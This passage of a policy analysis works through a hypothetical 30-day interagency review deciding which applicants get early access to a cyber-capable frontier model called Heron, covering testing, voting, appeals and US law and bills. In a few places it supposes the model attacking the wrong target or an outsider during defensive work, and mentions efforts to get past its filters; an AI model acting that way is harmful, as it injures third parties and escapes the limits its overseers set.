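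The developer could decline to submit Heron, because Executive Order 14409 gives agencies no power to demand it. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) expected the leading companies to agree to a short test anyway, because no company wants to skip a federal test and then face headlines about cyberattacks carried out with its model. Ball and Frazier imagined a launch days before the November elections, after which people could blame the model for a contested result.

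That reasoning is weaker for a small developer with little reputation to lose, and it does not apply to a Chinese developer. In return for testing, Commerce could promise not to restrict a reviewed model unless it had new evidence and gave written reasons. After what happened to Anthropic in June, many developers would probably accept 30 days of testing on those terms.

### Days 1 to 10: evidence and testing

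The developer would submit a safety case, a form of argument used in aviation and energy regulation. ARI's *After Mythos* divides it into a claim, the evidence for it, and the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Heron's developer might claim that its filters stop ordinary users from getting complete exploits, attach its test results, and admit that no attempt to get past the filters has lasted more than two weeks. It could add a report from its outside auditor. Six companies are due to hire such auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

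The tests should compare Heron with the best open-weight model when both have good tools. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points to evidence that a model's hacking ability depends heavily on the software that gives it tools and organizes its work. An open-weight model tested without that software might look far behind Heron, even if a well-equipped attacker could use it to nearly match Heron.

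Testing could lead to leaks. Warner's bill would give an NSA center the model's weights and everything needed to run it, so a breach of the NSA could expose the developer's most valuable property. Ball and Frazier warned that companies would stop cooperating unless CISA handled their information as carefully as it handles the flaws researchers report.

The review could limit the risk by allowing only one copy of the model's weights, kept at a single site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models under the order. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would receive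 the results but not the weights, and the developer could mark trade secrets for the secretariat to remove.

The Federation's main complaint is that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The research centers would help catch mistakes, but they are less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. For Heron, the center should send its results to the NSA, CISA and Commerce at the same time.

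### Days 11 to 18: the three applicants

The board would ask the same questions about each applicant:

| Interest | Question |
|---|---|
| Defense | How many people depend on the applicant's systems, and can it repair the flaws it finds? |
| Misuse | What could a thief do with the applicant's access that the best open-weight model does not already allow? |
| Control | Can the applicant protect its logins, and would it notice if the model attacked the wrong target? |
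| Intelligence and operations | Would access help US operations, or expose flaws that the VEP has allowed agencies to keep? |
| Commerce and foreign relations | How would admission or refusal affect American companies and alliances? |

The board would also need a time horizon, which the charter lacks. The natural choice is the time until an open-weight model is expected to match the one under review. If the research center expects that to take five months for Heron, the members should compare the harms and benefits over those five months.

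By day 14 the main parties might disagree as follows:

| Applicant | NSA | CISA | Commerce | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | Limit access, because a thief could easily steal its logins | Admit | Admit | Admit, if someone else pays |
| Allied government | Wait six months, because the ally may find flaws the NSA uses | Admit, because the ally shares what it finds | Admit, to reassure foreign customers | Admit |
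| Offensive contractor | Admit | Admit only if it reports every flaw | Wait, because foreign customers may object | Refuse under its usage policy |

**The hospital network.** The experts settle this case on day 16. Because the network has only four security staff, a vetted security firm will run Heron on the hospitals' systems and send them the results, so the hospitals won't have a login that someone could steal.

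CISA might be able to pay for vulnerability assessments at public and private organizations. Ball and Frazier note that its director can use the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund for this, but only after finding that a specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently. They think the wide release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify. A filtered release of Heron might not meet that condition.

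Most evidence on how much access helps comes from larger organizations. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined the large US firms that received Mythos Preview through Glasswing. These firms disclosed more flaws, with no detectable drop in report quality and no slowdown in fixes. A hospital network mostly runs software that other companies wrote, so it may find flaws it cannot fix.

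*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense institute RUSI, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders. The allied government has asked for two of these kinds of access at once. Its cyber agency wants to protect the power grid, and its AI institute wants to test Heron for dangerous behavior. The board could give the institute a short period of full access in a secure facility, and let the cyber agency use Heron only on systems in its own country.

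RUSI would apply familiar security principles such as time limits and least privilege, which means giving each user only the access the task requires. It asks whether the US government's own 30 days are the minimum needed for a cyber review or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The same test would apply to the ally's permission, which would last 90 days and cover only the two stated purposes.

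The NSA's position leaves out the risk that allies who are refused access will turn to other models. RUSI argues that the June cutoff showed allied users that they could lose access to an American model overnight, which encourages European governments to build their own models and others to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. Singapore's national program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. RUSI doubts that national projects will bring full independence, but if a country switches to Qwen, American developers still lose a customer and American agencies still lose influence.

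The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can demand information from developers and evaluate their models under published articles of the AI Act. RUSI objects that the American order lets the government see models first, using a classified threshold and criteria hidden from outsiders.

CISA's condition would close the gap in the VEP for offensive contractors that hand over only stolen data. If a contractor had to tell the agency that hired it about every flaw it used, the agency would normally have to submit those flaws for review.

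Officials can show favoritism at this stage, when they choose among applicants. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organization does. A rule for national party committees would then give both committees the same result.

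The board should therefore rule on types of organization where it can and give written reasons when it treats similar applicants differently. Officials could still write a criterion to favor a friend, but the friend's competitors would be able to read it.

### Day 19: the vote

The ally and the contractor go to the board, where several members want to use Heron themselves. Ball thinks governments are the only wholly legitimate organizations with a reason to want the world's software less secure. He fears that a regulator with sole power over releases would "hoard models from the public". The Next Web noted that in April the White House opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies while the NSA was already using it. The White House gave other reasons, so the episode does not prove Ball's theory, but it shows why excluded companies might believe it.

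Warner's bill would bar board members from votes that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. Read literally, this rule could exclude the NSA from many decisions about Heron. Excluding it completely would go too far, because an equities review exists to have agencies with opposed interests decide together, and CISA has interests too. The review could instead bar an agency with exclusive early access from voting on extending that access, and let the NSA cite flaws it fears losing only if the VEP had allowed it to keep them. Flaws that skipped the VEP through an exception would not count.

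The NSA's concern about the ally is legitimate within those limits. If the government has decided to keep a flaw secret, giving Heron to someone who will find and report it undoes that decision. But a rival model may find the flaw within months anyway, so the concern justifies at most a short delay.

The choice of chair also matters. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may seem the obvious body for this work. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to answer its questions (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), which would end in February 2027.

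The force could design the review, but if the director of national intelligence also chaired it, the chair would represent agencies that use hacking tools. The National Cyber Director has less stake in those tools. The National Security Council settles VEP appeals but has no role under Executive Order 14409, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. It could therefore hear appeals from this review too.

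The board votes 8 to 3 to admit the ally for 90 days, with the Defense Department, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opposed. It approves the contractor on CISA's condition, but the developer still refuses to sell, and the board cannot order it to.

### Days 20 to 30: reasons, appeal and delay

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that a developer should receive a written explanation of any decision, a way to get the restriction lifted and a right to appeal to another government authority. The ally should get the same, since it also faces limits.

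The Defense Department appeals on day 23. The council's committees uphold the vote on day 28 but add a condition that the ally's cyber agency may not share Heron with its intelligence service. The appeal stays within the executive branch, and a president who wanted a particular result could probably get it, although the written reasons would make that harder to hide.

The consequence of officials missing a deadline matters as much as the deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan that OpenAI published in June, under which the government would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model. Khan concludes that the evaluation would matter only to the extent that the evaluators had enough staff to finish it. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let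 the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails the evaluation.

Heron's review could set different rules for the two kinds of release if the board misses its day-30 deadline. The developer may then give the model to the vetted applicants that CISA supports, since waiting mostly hurts defenders. It would have to wait up to 30 more days to release the model publicly without the filters, since nobody could undo the exploits the model produced. Participating developers would agree to these terms in advance.

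The caseload looks manageable. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted four models a year, the board would have 20 reviews a year, with one or two under way at any time. The VEP, by contrast, could face hundreds of flaws from a single model. Testing is harder. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton considers the $15 million budget of CAISI, Commerce's testing center, too small to assess models systematically. The research centers would also need money.

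Many applicants would wait less than 30 days, because the charter lets undisputed cases go through without a vote. If the NSA had accepted the hospital network's plan at once, the security firm could have started on day 14.

### After day 30: new evidence and public reports

Restrictions should end when they stop helping. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, so a yearly review like the VEP's would be far too slow. If an open-weight model matched Heron's hacking skills, the limits on those skills would end unless an agency could show within three business days what the limits still prevented.

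The board could also tighten access in response to new evidence. If someone stole the security firm's login, or if Heron attacked an outsider during the hospital work, the board could suspend the firm's permission and leave the ally's in place. The Super Intelligence Force has already told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The board could use those reports as a trigger for tightening access.

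Two papers support decisions this specific. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) observes that developers' own safety frameworks mostly cover whether to release a model, and say less about how to release one that could help both attackers and defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes assigning each version of a model to a release tier based on standard tests of its offensive skills. Tiers would make the board's decisions more consistent, but testing Heron cannot show whether a hospital can keep a password safe.

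On day 60 the secretariat publishes a notice giving the outcome for each type of applicant, the vote, the number of days taken and whether anyone appealed. The notice leaves out the tests and the names of the hospitals. The yearly report also states how many models developers submitted and how many applicants the board refused, so that readers can calculate the shares they could not work out from the VEP's single page.

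Even this much could be difficult to publish. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its assessments, according to Tech Policy Press.

### What existing law allows

A president could create this review by executive order, and the next president could abolish it the same way. Executive Order 14409 already provides for voluntary testing and for the developer and the government to choose partners together. Without a statute, the rest of the review would require developers' consent.

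Ball and Frazier considered three laws that a president might use to make testing mandatory. They dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act because courts would probably reject the stretched reading that either would require. They took the Defense Production Act more seriously, since President Biden had used it to require reports of model tests. That act lets a president offer incentives to produce critical goods, gather information from industry, and tell companies to accept contracts needed for national defense. They did not think any of these powers clearly covered making a company hand over a model for vetting.

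The power over contracts might matter more to the third applicant. If the government called the contractor's work necessary for national defense, it could try to make Heron's developer accept the order. The developer could argue that the act does not let officials override its safety rules.

Their article, published on May 5, did not discuss export controls, which Commerce used against Anthropic five weeks later. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls Commerce's license demand an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter can stop a developer from serving foreign nationals, but it does not give officials a general power to test a model or choose among American users.

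Applied to Heron, a nationality-based ban like the June one would most restrict an applicant that wants the model for defense, and would not restrict the offensive applicant at all. The ally would lose access completely. The hospital network would keep access only if the security firm could keep its foreign staff away from the model. The contractor, whose staff are likely to be American citizens with security clearances, would keep full access.

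### What the pending bills would add

By early December, Congress had several bills that would give officials clearer powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version of that bill, which its sponsor has since revised. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) and *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (Biometric Update) cover two more.

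| Bill | Who would act | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce, with government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards and block dangerous releases |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Commerce Secretary | Restrict a model for a limited time |
| Secure AI Development Act | The NSA and the Attorney General | Get access 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for violations |
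| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | Test the most powerful models before they reach the market |

These powers mostly concern whether a developer may release or run a model. They would help if Heron's developer refused to submit it, but they would not settle whether a hospital or an ally should get it first. Warner's bill comes closest to addressing that question, because it would let infrastructure operators and their software suppliers use a secure NSA facility to test how a new model affects their systems before its public release. The hospital network could learn where it was vulnerable without receiving the model, but it would have to run the tests inside an agency that also collects software flaws to use for hacking.

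The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give Heron's developer a reason to watch what the model does at the security firm. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, and developers could release several generations of models in that time.

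The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed protections for developers. The Commerce Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding, and a 90-day final order based on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to include its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court in Washington.

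That version might not have shortened the June controls on Anthropic. They lasted 18 days, and a provisional order could have kept both models off the market for just as long, though Anthropic would have learned the reason on the first day. Commerce would also have struggled to justify a final order by arguing that Fable 5 helped attackers. Under the bill, a model's help with cyber weapons counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic found that weaker public models could do the same work. The bill separately covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but Amazon's report, as Anthropic described it, concerned help given to users. Commerce could not have sent an export letter over catastrophic risk instead, because the bill would have been the only way to restrict a model on those grounds.

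### The same applicants under other systems

| System | Hospital network | Allied government | Offensive contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equities review | Gets results through a security firm | Gets access for 90 days | Board approves with a condition, developer refuses |
| Company choice under published criteria | Probably gets in if it is secure enough | Developer decides, within export rules | Probably gets a refusal |
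| Independent assessment and NIST criteria | Gets in if it meets the criteria | Depends on whether the criteria cover foreign governments | Probably falls outside criteria meant for infrastructure |
| Interagency export licensing | Needs no license for American staff | Needs a license | Needs no license for American staff |
| Statute with court review | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |

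Letting the developer decide who gets access is the fastest system. If Heron's developer published its criteria in advance, it could admit the hospital network on the first day. But a developer may overlook someone important. Anthropic left CISA out of its first group for Mythos Preview, and the agency was still waiting in June, according to Defense One (2026). Rural hospitals are supposed to turn to CISA for help. Published criteria would have given CISA grounds to complain, but only the company could have changed the decision.

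Independent assessment is better at settling facts. A research center can measure how far Heron is ahead of open-weight models, which would narrow the disagreement between the NSA and CISA, but it cannot tell the board how much an ally's goodwill is worth. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would leave the final authorization to cleared agencies, so it still needs a procedure for resolving their disagreements. It would therefore work better as part of an equities review than as a replacement for one.

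Export licensing already has an interagency procedure. Under a 1995 executive order, Commerce sends license applications to the Defense, State and Energy departments, and disputes can rise through committees to the president. The process can take 90 days, three times as long as Heron's review. Neither CISA nor Health and Human Services is a regular reviewer. The system suits the ally's application, since the State and Defense departments would both review it, but it doesn't cover a hospital in Ohio that the developer has turned down.

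The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace the current arrangement with a statute. A president could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the action, and the developer could challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to override the decision. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model and that the June controls may have been legitimate. Its remedies would protect a developer from an arbitrary order better than any of the other systems.

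Courts would do less for the applicants. A judge can decide whether Commerce had evidence for restricting Heron, but is poorly placed to decide whether a hospital network or a foreign power grid should get the model first. A lawsuit could also easily outlast the head start. Congress could give rejected applicants a right to written reasons and a quick appeal within the government, and reserve court review for orders that take a model off the market.
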